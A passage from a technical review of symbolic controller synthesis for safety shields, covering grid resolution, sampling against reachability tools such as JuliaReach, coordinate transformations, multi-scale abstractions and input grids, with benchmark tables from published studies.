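The largest pFaces instance with a published controller is a seven-variable model of a BMW 320i avoiding an obstacle on a two-lane road. Its grid works out to about 470 million cells and 130 inputs. The designers kept it this small by making some axes very coarse. Speeds from 12 to 21 metres per second are divided into three cells, each 3 metres per second wide. The hardest braking lowers the speed by only 0.4 metres per second in a 0.1-second period, far less than a cell's width. As with the braking car at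 short periods, the abstraction therefore never guarantees that braking reaches a lower speed cell, and the controller has to rely on steering.

### Using the structure of the equations

In many systems, each variable depends directly on only a few others. The vehicle's next position along the first axis depends on its current position along that axis, its heading and the input, but not on its position along the other axis. *Abstractions for Symbolic Controller Synthesis are Composable* proves that a tool can build the transitions from smaller modules, each involving only a few variables, and still obtain a feedback refinement relation.

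For the vehicle, the modules cover 51 × 35 combinations for each position axis and 35 for the heading, so each input requires computing 3,605 box sides instead of 91,035 boxes. Computing the sides separately loses nothing, because a growth bound always produces a box, and a box is fixed by its extent along each axis. On a traffic model whose roads interact only with their neighbours, pFaces built such modules for more than 100 variables in a few seconds. But solving the safety game still means deciding every combination of cells, and with 100 variables even two cells per axis would give about 10³⁰ of them.

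Shrinking the game as well requires splitting the control problem. Meyer and Dimarogonas (2017), in *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis*, did this for an eight-room building whose temperatures had to pass through a prescribed sequence of ranges within two hours. They divided the building into five subsystems of two rooms each, some of them overlapping. Each subsystem had its own controller and treated the other rooms as disturbances, on the assumption that the controllers there worked as required.

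The counts show how much this saves. With 80 cells and 5 inputs per room, a single abstraction needs 80⁸ × 5⁸ = 6.6 × 10²⁰ successor boxes. Three of the subsystems control both of their rooms and two control only one, so together they need

3 × 80² × 5² + 2 × 80² × 5 = 544,000.

The algorithm splits cells only where the task requires it, so it needed only 9,933 boxes and 36 seconds. When applied to the whole building, it had found nothing after 64 hours.

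The decomposition makes the result more conservative, because each subsystem must allow for anything its neighbours might do within their assumed ranges. In the building the effect is small. Through an open door, a 1-degree difference in the next room's temperature changes a room's temperature by at most 0.05 degrees in one 30-minute period, and the finest cells are 0.125 degrees wide. If heat passed between rooms ten times as easily, the same uncertainty would spread over several cells. Meyer and Dimarogonas therefore recommend the method for large but weakly coupled systems. They also warn that the lost information may force so much extra refinement that the decomposition does not reduce the computation.

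A shield is harder to split into subsystems than this task. Each subsystem can assume only that the others stay somewhere in their winning regions, which may be wide, and refining the grid does not eliminate this uncertainty. In the braking-car example, distance and speed cannot be separated. A controller that sees only the distance must assume that the car may be moving at any speed the other controller allows, so it deletes every distance unless the car is standing still.

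### Compacting the finished shield

Neighbouring cells in a finished shield often allow the same actions. The tool paper by Brorholt and colleagues gives an algorithm called CAAP that merges such cells into larger boxes called regions. It starts with every cell as a region and extends one region at a time along one axis. The extended region must contain only cells with the same allowed actions, must not overlap a finished region, and must not cut into another region in a way that leaves a remainder that is not a box. The result is a decision tree that compares one variable with a threshold at each step and ends in a set of allowed actions.

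| Model | Cells | Synthesis (s) | Compaction (s) | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 | 53 | 2,972 |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 1,430 | 21 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24 |

The compact shield allows exactly the same actions as the original in every state, which matters for learning. Majumdar and colleagues also compress the finished controller, by a factor of about 7,000 on average, but their network returns a single input for each cell, so it cannot serve as a permissive shield.

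CAAP runs after the game is solved, so Coshy still has to compute and solve the full grid. Synthesis time depends on the number of simulations as well as the number of cells. The boost converter has a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long, because its outcomes are so random that Coshy ran 180 simulations for each cell and action instead of 9. The number of sample points per cell also rises exponentially with the number of variables.

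Compaction slows the growth of the stored shield under refinement. A large block of cells with the same actions needs few regions at any resolution, so most regions lie along the curved boundaries between blocks. The ball's grid has 1,300 cells along one axis and 550 along the other, so a single staircase-shaped boundary across it has at most about 1,850 steps, which is the same order of magnitude as the 2,972 regions. Halving the cell width should therefore about double the number of regions while quadrupling the number of cells. With n variables, each halving should multiply the number of regions by about 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than the factor of 2ⁿ for cells but still exponential in n.

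### How many variables fit

Majumdar and colleagues' machine could not hold all the transitions for a system with five variables. The seven-variable BMW model required parallel hardware and some very coarse axes. Coogan and Arcak's road network had eight variables but only 3,600 cells. The largest number of variables in a published controller is therefore a poor guide to the resolution a shield could have. As of August 2026, *CSymPlan* (2026) still calls state-space explosion the main limitation of symbolic control. For robot arms with many joints, it computes the controller on a model with fewer dimensions instead of one that includes every joint.

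Better-shaped cells cannot remove the exponential growth completely, at least for systems without inputs. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) treats an abstraction as a lossy compression of the system's trajectories and derives a lower bound on the average squared distance between the abstract trajectories and the real ones. For N cells of any shape and n variables, the bound is proportional to N^{−2/n}. Once an abstraction is close to this limit, halving the typical distance therefore takes about 2ⁿ times as many cells, the same factor as for a grid of boxes. However, the bound is on the average over all trajectories, while a shield needs accuracy mainly near the edge of the winning region and where the allowed actions change. A partition that is fine only in those places can have far fewer cells than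 a uniform grid that is equally fine there.

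## Resolution sweeps: how the winning region changes with cell size

Run times show what a finer grid costs. To find out what it gains, an experiment has to keep the system fixed and change only the cell width. In their 2023 study, Brorholt and colleagues did this for the bouncing ball and three other systems:

- In cruise control, a car follows another as closely as it can without crashing. Both cars may accelerate, brake or keep their speed.
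- A DC-DC converter turns 10 volts into 15 and must stay within half a volt of that target.
- An oil pump feeds a tank from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random deviations. The volume must stay between two limits, and a pump that has been switched off must stay off for two seconds.

All the variables in a system have the same cell width η, whatever their units. A sweep therefore refines all of them at once and cannot show which variable needed smaller cells.

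### How sampling builds the transitions

The method finds a cell's successors by placing n evenly spaced points along each axis of the cell, simulating one period from each point, and listing the cells where the simulations end. Brorholt (2022) had first tried to derive the ball's successor sets exactly in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, but for cells from which the ball might hit the ground, the algebra software returned intermediate equations hundreds of lines long.

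Randomness can be sampled like an extra variable or replaced by its worst case, which for the ball is the bounce that loses the most speed.

This method misses some successors. In free flight, a cell becomes a slanted parallelogram, and an edge of the parallelogram can cut through a grid cell that contains none of its corners. With n = 2, only the corners are sampled, so that grid cell does not appear in the list.

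To measure how often this happens, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball, applied a random action to each, and checked whether the move was in the list. For cell widths up to 1, three points per axis covered more than 99 per cent of the moves. Adding points increased coverage more than narrowing the cells did.

This average is a poor measure of how well the list covers the hardest states, which are those within one period of hitting the ground, where part of a cell bounces and part does not. They make up fewer than 3 per cent of the states in the tested range, so the overall figure could still be 99 per cent even if the list missed a third of the moves from them.

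### Three systems on coarse and fine grids

The table shows whether the winning region contained the initial state, and how long the computation took.

| System | Cell width | Cells | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | no, 1 min 50 s | – | – |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | yes, 13 min | yes, 23 min | yes, 36 min |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | no, 3 min | – | – |
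| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | yes, 32 min | yes, 1 h 37 min | yes, 5 h 23 min |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | yes, 41 s | no, 1 min 50 s | no, 3 min 30 s |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | yes, 3 min 43 s | yes, 9 min | yes, 18 min |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | yes, 16 min | yes, 38 min | yes, 1 h 19 min |

For cruise control and the oil pump, halving the cell width turned a failure into a shield. The cause of the failure follows from the direction of the sampling error. Sampling gives the adversary fewer moves than the exact game on the same cells, and over-estimating the successor sets gives it more. On any one grid, therefore,

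region from over-estimated successors ⊆ region from exact successors ⊆ region from sampled successors.

If the largest of these regions doesn't contain the initial state, neither do the other two. On the grid of 190,000 cells, no reachability tool, however precise, could have found a shield for the car's initial state, because the abstraction merges the states in each cell.

The argument assumes that every simulated outcome can occur and that all the methods treat the edge of the grid the same way. Only the finer grid shows that the car can be kept safe, and the evidence for this is statistical.

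A "no" in the table therefore means what Mattila and colleagues would call a "maybe". The sampled game has no counterpart to their optimistic abstraction, so a designer who stopped at the coarse grid could not have told whether an initial state was unwinnable or only needed smaller cells.

For the converter, by contrast, sampling two points per axis at width 0.05 gave a shield, but with three or four points the initial state was losing. By the inclusions above, the exact game on this grid has no shield for that state either. The n = 2 shield exists only because the sampling missed transitions, yet it passed the same statistical test as the others. Merging states into cells makes the game too hard and sampling makes it too easy, and here the two errors happened to offset each other. A designer who tried only n = 2 would have obtained shields at three widths, with no sign that the coarsest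 grid was too coarse.

The sweeps test only two or three widths per system, so they locate the threshold only roughly. It lies between 0.5 and 1 for the car, between 0.1 and 0.2 for the pump, and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the converter when n is at least 3. For the ball, the remark about coarser grids in the Coshy paper by Brorholt and colleagues does not specify the widths above 0.02 at which the shield shrinks or vanishes.

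### Sampling against JuliaReach

The 2023 study computed successors in both ways only for the ball. It used two grids for this system, one of width 0.02, on which JuliaReach found no shield, and one of width 0.01.

| Method | Width 0.02 (900,000 cells) | Width 0.01 (3.6 million cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, n = 2 | 1 min 50 s, unsafe run found | 16 min 49 s, no unsafe run |
| Sampling, n = 4 | 2 min 14 s, no unsafe run | 19 min, no unsafe run |
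| Sampling, n = 8 | 4 min 2 s, no unsafe run | 27 min 21 s, no unsafe run |
| Sampling, n = 16 | 11 min 3 s, no unsafe run | 56 min 32 s, no unsafe run |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | – | 24 h 30 min, initial state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | – | 41 h 5 min, shield with a guarantee |

The two JuliaReach rows use the same grid, game and merging of states and differ only in the time step, so the failure with the longer step is due entirely to over-estimated successor sets. A likely reason is the timing of the bounce. A ball falling at 10 metres per second covers 2 centimetres, or two cells, in 0.002 seconds. If the tool can locate the moment of impact only to within one step, its error in the height after the bounce is of that order.

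JuliaReach therefore needed both narrow cells and a short step. This is consistent with the condition in the convergence proofs that a loss proportional to η and a fixed excess must together fit within one margin, although those proofs do not cover a bouncing ball.

At width 0.02 the cause is less certain. Sampling kept finding a shield as the number of points per cell rose from 16 to 256, which suggests that the exact game has one and that JuliaReach missed it because of over-estimation. But JuliaReach allows every random bounce between the weakest and the strongest, while sampling can be restricted to the worst one, so some of JuliaReach's additional transitions may be real.

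On a grid of 520,000 cells of width 0.02 in Brorholt's thesis, going from 16 to 256 sample points per cell changed the sampled shield's allowed actions in 88 cells and made the shield more restrictive. At width 0.01, the sampled shield largely agrees with the JuliaReach shield, which is slightly more cautious.

The guarantee increased computing time about 130-fold, from 19 minutes to 41 hours. JuliaReach spent about 20 milliseconds on each pair of cell and action because it had to advance a set of states through 100 steps. The ball's linear dynamics make this an easy case for such a tool. The longest experiment in Brorholt and colleagues' reproduction package is listed at around 80 hours, which may be why the study has so few over-estimated grids to compare.

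At width 0.02, the sampling times fit a fixed time of about 100 seconds plus 2.2 seconds for each sample point per cell. At width 0.01, the time per point is about four times as long, in line with the number of cells, but the fixed time is ten times as long, at about 1,000 seconds. With n = 4 at this width, the fixed time accounts for most of the 19 minutes. It is presumably spent mostly on solving the game, which needs more rounds on a finer grid and more work in each round.

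### What a million safe runs show

Sampling does not prove a shield safe, so Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield by letting an agent choose actions at random while the shield corrected them. If a million runs are all safe, the probability of an unsafe run is below about 5 in a million with 99 per cent confidence. This matches the interval they give for the probability of a safe run with the car, the pump and the converter, 99.9995 to 100 per cent. For the ball, their lower bound is 99.9999 per cent, which would require about five million runs without a failure, but they mention only a million.

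For two-minute runs of the ball, a failure rate of 5 in a million would still allow one failure in about nine months of continuous play. The bound also applies only to the agent, starting states and simulated system used in the test. It does not show that every allowed action is safe in every state of its cell, as the soundness proof does when successors are exact or over-estimated.

Testing reveals an error in the shield only if the agent reaches the cell containing it, so the choice of agent matters. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to avoid danger and would rarely test the shield. But for the ball, a random agent is also a mild test. It usually hits the ball within a few tenths of a second after the ball rises past 4 metres, so the ball gains speed and soon stays far from the states where the shield has to intervene. The shield with n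 = 2 at width 0.02 still failed with the random agent.

An agent that never hits the ball is more demanding, because the shield has to force every hit. Brorholt's thesis tests such an agent, called the layabout, under a shield with cells of width 0.02 and 256 points per cell. Nine evaluations, each of 1,000 two-minute runs, produced no dead ball. This limits the probability of an unsafe run to about 1 in 2,000, which is a much weaker bound than the one from the million random runs, but it applies to a more demanding agent.

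An adversarial agent that searched for the shield's gaps would be an even harder test. The test could also start runs in the 88 cells where two sampling densities disagree, since a missing transition is most likely to matter there.

### A sweep with exact successor sets

The thesis also contains a sweep that uses no sampling. In its random walk, a player must travel a distance of more than 1 before time 1. A fast move covers 0.17 and takes 0.05, a slow one covers 0.10 and takes 0.12, and each of these numbers can vary by up to ±0.04. A move shifts a cell and widens it by the same amount everywhere, so a formula gives the cell's exact successor set, which is a box. The only loss of precision therefore comes from dividing the state space into cells.

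In the worst case, a fast move covers a distance of 0.13 and takes 0.09 units of time. Eight such moves finish the course at time 0.72, so the real player has plenty of time to spare. On the grid, the adversary rounds both numbers to whole cells, always against the player. With cells of width 0.05, the distance is 2.6 cells and rounds down to 2, or 0.10. The time is 1.8 cells and rounds up to 2, also 0.10. After eleven moves, the player has covered 1.10, but the time is also 1.10.

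Brorholt drew the winning regions for four widths and reported that the initial state first has a safe action at a width of 0.02. The thesis does not give the sizes of the regions, but they can be derived from its rules. The last two columns of the table give areas within the unit square of distance and time.

| Cell width | Cells | Gain per fast move | Time per fast move | Time at the finish | Winning region | Both moves allowed |
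|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10, too late | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 576 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10, too late | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 3,600 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0.005 | 57,600 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Exact state known | – | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Reducing the cell width from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of cells but does not improve the worst case for the fast move, so the winning region grows only from 0.36 to 0.41. At 0.005, both worst-case numbers are whole multiples of the cell width, and the grid recovers almost all of the true winning region. A width of 0.01 would also give the right speeds, with a quarter as many cells. As in the scalar example, the result depends on how the numbers in the system line up with the grid as well as on the number of cells.

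Coarse cells shrink the area where the player may choose between the two moves more than they shrink the winning region. At a cell width of 0.1, the grid keeps 59 per cent of the true winning region but only 43 per cent of the area where the player has a choice. A slow move gains 0.06 in the worst case, which is less than one cell, so on this grid it may make no progress. Brorholt suspects that the shield used to train the agents in the thesis, with a cell width of 0.02, ruled out some better strategies.

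The table also shows that the result for the initial state does not measure how much of the winning region a grid recovers. At width 0.05 the initial state is losing, so the grid would count as a failure if only success or failure were reported, although its winning region is two thirds of the true size. At width 0.02 the initial state is winning, but 15 per cent of the true region is still missing.

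### What other studies report

Few studies report the size of the winning region at different cell widths. One exception is Ivanova and Girard's heated-rooms example, described in the section on sampling periods, but it compares only two uniform grids.

More often the result is only whether a problem was solved. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) ran SCOTS on a set of control problems and marked each as solved, failed or out of time after three hours. SCOTS did very well on problems with two variables. Within the time limit it failed on five problem instances, four of which had four or more variables. Failures and time-outs call for opposite changes to the grid, since a failure may mean the cells are too wide and a time-out means there are too many.

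Run time is the other common measure. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Uncertain Linear Systems against ω-Regular Properties* (2021) compares the run times of eight methods for computing a controller, including ROCS, and marks those that had not finished after six hours. It sets the smallest width for ROCS at 0.001 for both states and inputs, to match the precision of one of its own methods. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) also uses 0.001, in an interval method for a DC-DC converter, and compares it with SCOTS, CoSyMA and other tools by run time and abstraction size. A run time at a single precision does not show whether a setting ten times coarser would have produced nearly the same region.

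The resolution parameter is a poor substitute for measuring the winning region. In Li and Liu's interval method, the system determines how much of the true winning set the method recovers at a given smallest box width. In the random walk, halving the width could enlarge the winning region a great deal or hardly at all.

The volume of a winning region is the number of winning cells times the volume of one cell. This volume is hard to interpret without the size of the true region, which is usually unknown. For systems with random noise, *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* (2021) defines the approximation error as the volume of the true winning region that the controller misses. It bounds this error by computing an outer region that is certain to contain the true one. A finer grid enlarges the controller's inner region, and in the paper's numerical example the inner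 and outer regions come close to each other. The optimistic abstraction of Mattila and colleagues could provide the same kind of bound for a shield, because its non-losing cells form such an outer region.

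## Comparisons of grid designs: transformed, multi-scale and reshaped cells

The sweeps varied the cell width, but within each grid every cell was an axis-aligned box of the same size. With the same number of cells, a designer can also draw the boxes in other coordinates, change their proportions, or use small ones only where they are needed. Several studies compare such a design with a uniform grid on the same task.

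### Boxes in new coordinates

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* starts from a map f that gives each state s new coordinates f(s). For the oscillator with an obstacle at the centre, f turns position and velocity into an angle and a radius. The grid then consists of boxes in the new coordinates, and three steps give the successor set of a box C under an action:

1. Find all real states whose new coordinates lie in C. This set is f⁻¹(C).
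2. Move these states forward by one period with the real dynamics F.
3. Apply f to the end points and list every box that contains one of them.

The successor rule is f ∘ F ∘ f⁻¹, so the designer does not need to derive equations of motion in the new coordinates. When the controller runs, it computes f(s), finds the box that contains it, and looks up the allowed actions.

The method is sound because f⁻¹(C) is a cell of the original state space, though an unusually shaped one. These cells partition the state space, and the soundness proof in the first section does not require cells to be boxes. The argument also holds if f gives several states the same coordinates. Those states then share a cell, which makes the shield more cautious.

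If f is not one-to-one, the paper's formula can label an unsafe box as safe. A box C is safe if every state in f⁻¹(C) is safe, but the formula tests whether C lies inside f(φ), the image of the safe set. For example, if f(x) = |x| and only non-negative x are safe, every box passes the test, although half of the states are unsafe. The maps in the paper's three case studies are one-to-one, so they avoid this problem.

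The paper's three case studies compare a uniform grid in the original coordinates with one in the new coordinates. The last two columns give the size of the finished shield as a decision tree.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after | Tree nodes before | Tree nodes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle, radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s | 4,913 | 544 |
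| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s | 940 | 49 |
| Cart-pole | angle, shifted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s | 99 | 32 |

The satellite moves like the oscillator, but it can also steer inwards or outwards, which changes its radius by 1 per cent per period. It must avoid several discs and stay within a distance of 2 from the centre. If the original grid is square, it has 420 cells along each axis, each about 0.0095 wide. At radius 0.5, one outward move increases the radius by 0.005, and the adversary can cancel this by restarting closer to the centre in the same cell. The shield therefore excludes a large zone around the central obstacle, although flying ahead is safe there. In polar coordinates, flying ahead maps each radius interval onto itself, so this zone disappears.

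For the ball, the new coordinate is the mechanical energy, 9.81p + v²/2 for a mass of 1 kilogram, which stays constant in flight. On the original grid, a restart within a cell of width η can lower this energy by up to (9.81 + |v|)η joules. A ball that just reaches 4 metres has 39 joules and stays in the air for 18 periods. During one flight, the adversary can remove up to 5 joules with η = 0.02 and could remove all 39 with η = 0.2.

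On the energy grid, the adversary gains energy only at a bounce or a hit. If the 650 cells are 25 energy intervals by 26 velocity intervals, each energy interval is 4 joules wide. The controller can then lose up to 4 joules at a bounce, about as much as over a whole flight on the fine grid, which may be why the two shields look alike. Using energy and height as coordinates makes every cell unsafe, because they determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling.

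The transformation probably saves less time than the 19 minutes in the table suggests. In the resolution sweeps, cells of width 0.01 took 19 minutes, while cells of width 0.02 took about 2 minutes. The transformation's speedup over a grid with cells of similar width is closer to 100 times than 900 times.

In the cart-pole problem, a cart must balance a pole by pushing left or right every 0.02 seconds. No conserved quantity helps here, so the team derived the map from a failed computation. On a 20 × 20 grid in the original coordinates, the computation eventually removes every cell, but the cells that remain after three rounds of the game show roughly where each push becomes necessary. The team fitted a cubic polynomial through the middle of this band and replaced the angular velocity with the distance from the curve as the second coordinate. In the new coordinates, a grid of 400 cells produces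 a shield. A poor fit would have made the shield less permissive but not unsafe, since the soundness argument holds for any such map.

This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because the failed grid and the successful one have the same number of cells. The cell counts in the table are for grids the team chose because their shields looked similar in a plot, but neither shield in a pair allows everything the other allows. This mismatch could explain a reduction from 900 cells to 400, but not an 800-fold reduction. The team also computed the successors by sampling, so the soundness theorem does not cover the shields.

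A transformation mainly reduces the effect of lumping, since restarts no longer push the state across the natural motion of the system. It can also improve the labels. For example, a disc around the origin becomes a rectangle in polar coordinates. But it may worsen over-estimation, because a tool that works with boxes must first enclose the curved set f⁻¹(C).

Halving the width of the new boxes still multiplies their number by 2ⁿ, and the exponent falls only if a variable drops out. For the uncontrolled oscillator with a central obstacle, the radius alone would be enough. In the cart-pole problem, the team left out the cart's position and speed from the start, because neither appears in the pole's equations or in the safety condition. At 30 cells per axis, this cuts 810,000 cells to 900, a far bigger reduction than the transformation gives. Finding a good map for the satellite and the ball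 took physical insight, and a system without such structure may not have a good map.

### Better proportions for the same volume

Weber and colleagues keep upright boxes and the number of cells, and change only the boxes' proportions. They minimise the expected number of successors per cell and input,

E(η) = ∏ᵢ (pᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼηⱼ) / ηᵢ,

where A is the identity matrix plus e^{Lτ}. The vector p contains the contributions of disturbance and sensor error, which do not depend on the cell. Each factor is the average number of cells that the successor box touches along one axis.

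The off-diagonal entries of A show why proportions matter. Take a car with position cells η₁ wide, speed cells η₂ wide, a period of 1 second and an acceleration that may be off by 0.1 metres per second squared. The formula becomes

E = (2 + (η₂ + 0.1)/η₁) · (2 + 0.2/η₂).

A cell that covers a wide range of speeds spreads out the car's next position, so the speed width η₂ should be small compared with the position width η₁. But if η₂ is too small, the disturbance alone pushes the speed across several cells. With η₁η₂ = 1, square cells have 6.8 successors on average. The best proportions, about 2.3 metres by 0.43 metres per second, reduce the average to 5.5.

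Without the disturbance, this problem has no solution, because narrowing the speed cells always lowers E further towards 4. Weber and colleagues prove exactly when a unique minimum exists, and some measurement error in every variable is sufficient. They also show that the problem is convex in the logarithms of the widths, so standard solvers find the global minimum.

They tested the method on the double pendulum described in the section on sampling periods. Dividing each axis into 118 intervals gives about 194 million cells. The optimised grid has almost the same number of cells but divides the axes into 114, 378, 67 and 67 intervals.

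| | Equal division | Optimised proportions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 55.7 billion | 30.3 billion | 46% |
| Computing time | 2.5 hours | 73 minutes | 51% |
| Memory | 206 GB | 134 GB | 35% |

These figures correspond to about 57 successors per cell and input before and 31 after. This reduction would not quite offset the doubling in cells from halving the cell width along one axis, and halving it along all four would multiply the number of cells by 16. The number of cells still grows with the same exponent as the cell width shrinks, but the designer gets a better result from the same number of cells.

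Making successor boxes narrower relative to the cells reduces both lumping and over-estimation. But E includes real and spurious transitions across the whole grid, regardless of where the unsafe states are. A grid with the fewest transitions does not necessarily have the largest winning region, and Weber and colleagues did not test this on a safety task.

### Coarse cells first

Multi-scale methods use large cells wherever they suffice. Girard and colleagues developed the method behind CoSyMA for incrementally stable systems, pairing moves of shorter duration with finer grids. Moves of each duration end on their own grid, and halving the duration and the grid spacing together keeps the precision ε the same on every scale.

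The algorithm starts from the points of the coarsest lattice. If one of the longest moves leads to a point from which the system can stay safe, the algorithm skips the shorter ones. It computes transitions only when the search reaches them. This forward search is possible because every move in these models has a single successor.

For the DC-DC converter, the uniform model at ε = 0.05 had 936,000 states and took 9.2 seconds, while the multi-scale model had 6,000 states and took 0.6 seconds. The uniform model's controller could keep 93 per cent of its starting points safe, and the multi-scale model's controller 92 per cent. These percentages refer to very different sets, because the multi-scale model starts only from the coarsest lattice, which has a few hundred points in the safe set. For a second system, the multi-scale grid reduced the model from 5.2 million states to 34,000.

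Girard and colleagues also tested how the method scales by regulating the temperatures in buildings with three, four and five rooms. The models had 2,000, 45,000 and 1,077,000 states, and the computation took 0.2, 6 and 312 seconds. For five rooms, a uniform lattice with the finest spacing used would have about 10¹¹ points in the safe set, roughly 100,000 times the number of states in their model. But each additional room still multiplies the number of states by more than 20, and they say that the combinatorial explosion remains.

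This method limits how permissive a shield can be, because in each state the controller allows only the modes that are safe for the longest possible duration. If one mode is safe for 4 time units and another for only 1, the controller never allows the second, although a learning agent might prefer it.

### Several layers without incremental stability

Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications*, extend the idea to systems whose trajectories may separate and which are subject to disturbances. Each layer is an ordinary abstraction with over-estimated successor sets, and the period again doubles with the cell width. One round of the algorithm works as follows:

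1. On the coarsest layer, find the cells from which some action keeps the system inside the current safe region for one period.
2. Treat the remaining cells as undecided. On the next finer layer, compute transitions only for these and run the same test.
3. Continue down to the finest layer and discard whatever is still undecided.
4. Store the surviving region on the finest grid and start again from the coarsest layer.

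The algorithm stops when a round discards nothing.

Because the new version runs only one step per layer, it can keep a coarse cell that leads into a region that only fine cells can keep safe. An earlier version solved the whole game on the coarsest layer before moving to a finer one, so it kept a coarse cell only if the system could stay safe among other coarse cells. On an example with circular motion around obstacles, the earlier version used the coarsest cells only in a small region. The new one used them almost everywhere except near the obstacles and the edge of the safe set, and ran twice as fast.

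The final region is guaranteed to contain every state that is winning in the ordinary game on the finest grid, so starting with coarse cells loses none of them. It may contain more, because a long move gives the adversary fewer chances to restart. However, Hsu and colleagues guarantee safety only at the sampling instants, which are far apart on the coarse layers.

The algorithm saves work only by not computing some of the fine transitions. With two variables, all the coarser layers together have at most a third as many cells as the finest one, so they add little computation. But a program that computes every layer in full does more work than the finest grid alone requires, as Hsu and colleagues point out in their companion paper on safety and reachability.

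On the converter, the new algorithm was much faster than SCOTS with many layers and slightly slower with only one. With six layers, the two coarsest covered most of the safe set. An eighth layer contributed no cells, while in the earlier version the fifth contributed none. So the coarsest useful layer has cells 0.032 wide, 64 times the width of the finest (0.0005), and a period of 4 time units.

Girard and colleagues' controller for the same converter and safe set also never held a mode for longer than 4 units, although it could choose 8, 16 or 32. This agreement follows from the converter's equations. Even in the mode where the current changes more slowly, it falls by roughly 0.07 per unit, so holding the mode for 8 units would take it out of the safe range, which is only 0.4 wide, whatever the grid.

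Both methods reduce the computation needed to use the finest grid, but neither makes its transitions less spurious. In the best case, only cells near a boundary need the finest width, and each halving of that width multiplies their number by 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead of 2ⁿ, as happens with the regions of a compacted shield. The converter fits this pattern, since its 6,000 multi-scale states are about six times the roughly 970 grid points along one axis of the uniform model, but one example cannot confirm the rate.

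### Cells with their own controllers

All the designs so far apply one input to a whole cell for a whole move. *Dionysos.jl* (Calbert, Banse and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package without this restriction. Its cells can be boxes or ellipsoids and can overlap, and an abstract action can be a small feedback controller that chooses the input from the exact state.

In the scalar example x⁺ = 1.5x + u, let u range from −0.5 to 0.5 and treat the whole interval from −1 to 1 as a single cell. The rule u = −0.5x gives x⁺ = x, so every state stays in the cell, and one cell with one transition recovers the entire winning region. The inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would also be enough if the controller could choose among them according to x. With a constant input, the cell would expand to a width of 3, so part of it would always fall outside the safe region.

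Feedback thus removes the main effect of lumping and would let the car in front of the pillar steer left or right depending on its position. Ellipsoids help because a linear map turns one ellipsoid into another, so a rotation adds no false corners. Calbert and colleagues choose the cell shapes and the feedback together by convex optimisation. Overlap between cells gives the adversary back some of its choice, because the abstraction must list every cell that contains a possible end point.

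Under this scheme, a shield could still filter an agent's actions by allowing every input that takes the exact state into one of the listed successor cells. But the package uses fewer cells partly because it covers only the part of the state space that a given task needs, so the shield would exclude any safe states outside that part.

With constant inputs, the spreading of trajectories limits the size of a cell. With feedback, the strength of the inputs limits it instead, which can allow much larger cells. However, the number of cells of a given size needed to fill a region still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer's limit covers only systems without inputs, so it does not settle how far feedback can help.

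## Learning experiments: input grids, restricted actions and reward

A finer or better-shaped state grid lets a shield accept more states, but the shield can still allow only actions included in the abstraction. Most tools take these actions from an input grid, a finite set of constant inputs, while many machines accept a continuous range. Omitting the inputs between grid points can remove some winning states from the shield and some useful actions from a learning agent's choices.

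### What an input grid leaves out

In the scalar example x⁺ = 1.5x + u, restricting the inputs to the grid {−0.3, 0, 0.3} moved the edge of the winning region from 1 to 0.6, although the machine could apply any input from −0.5 to 0.5. In general, if the strongest input on the grid is ū, the controller can stop the state from growing only when 1.5x − ū ≤ x, that is, when x ≤ 2ū. Refining the state grid cannot raise this limit, because even a controller that knew x exactly would fail from every state beyond it.

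All the input grids in the table except the last consist of the multiples of a spacing μ that lie in the range.

| Spacing μ | Number of inputs | Strongest input | Winning region ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| only −0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two inputs at the ends of the range recover the whole region, while seven inputs do not recover all of it because they miss the ends. A designer should therefore include the extreme inputs even if this makes the spacing uneven. If a machine has m input variables that enter the equations linearly, the strongest push in any direction comes from a corner of the input box, so the grid should include all 2^m corners.

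Intermediate inputs help against disturbances. With the inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the formula for the robust winning region held for disturbances δ up to 1/4. Without the input 0, it holds only up to 1/6, because a full push from the middle plus a large disturbance overshoots the other side. With the whole continuous range of inputs, it holds up to 1/3.

Intermediate inputs also matter for learning. If the only inputs are −0.5 and 0.5, the agent can choose between them only where |x| is at most 1/3. Both inputs have the maximum magnitude, so if the reward penalises energy use, the agent incurs the maximum energy penalty at every step, although an input near 0 would often be safe.

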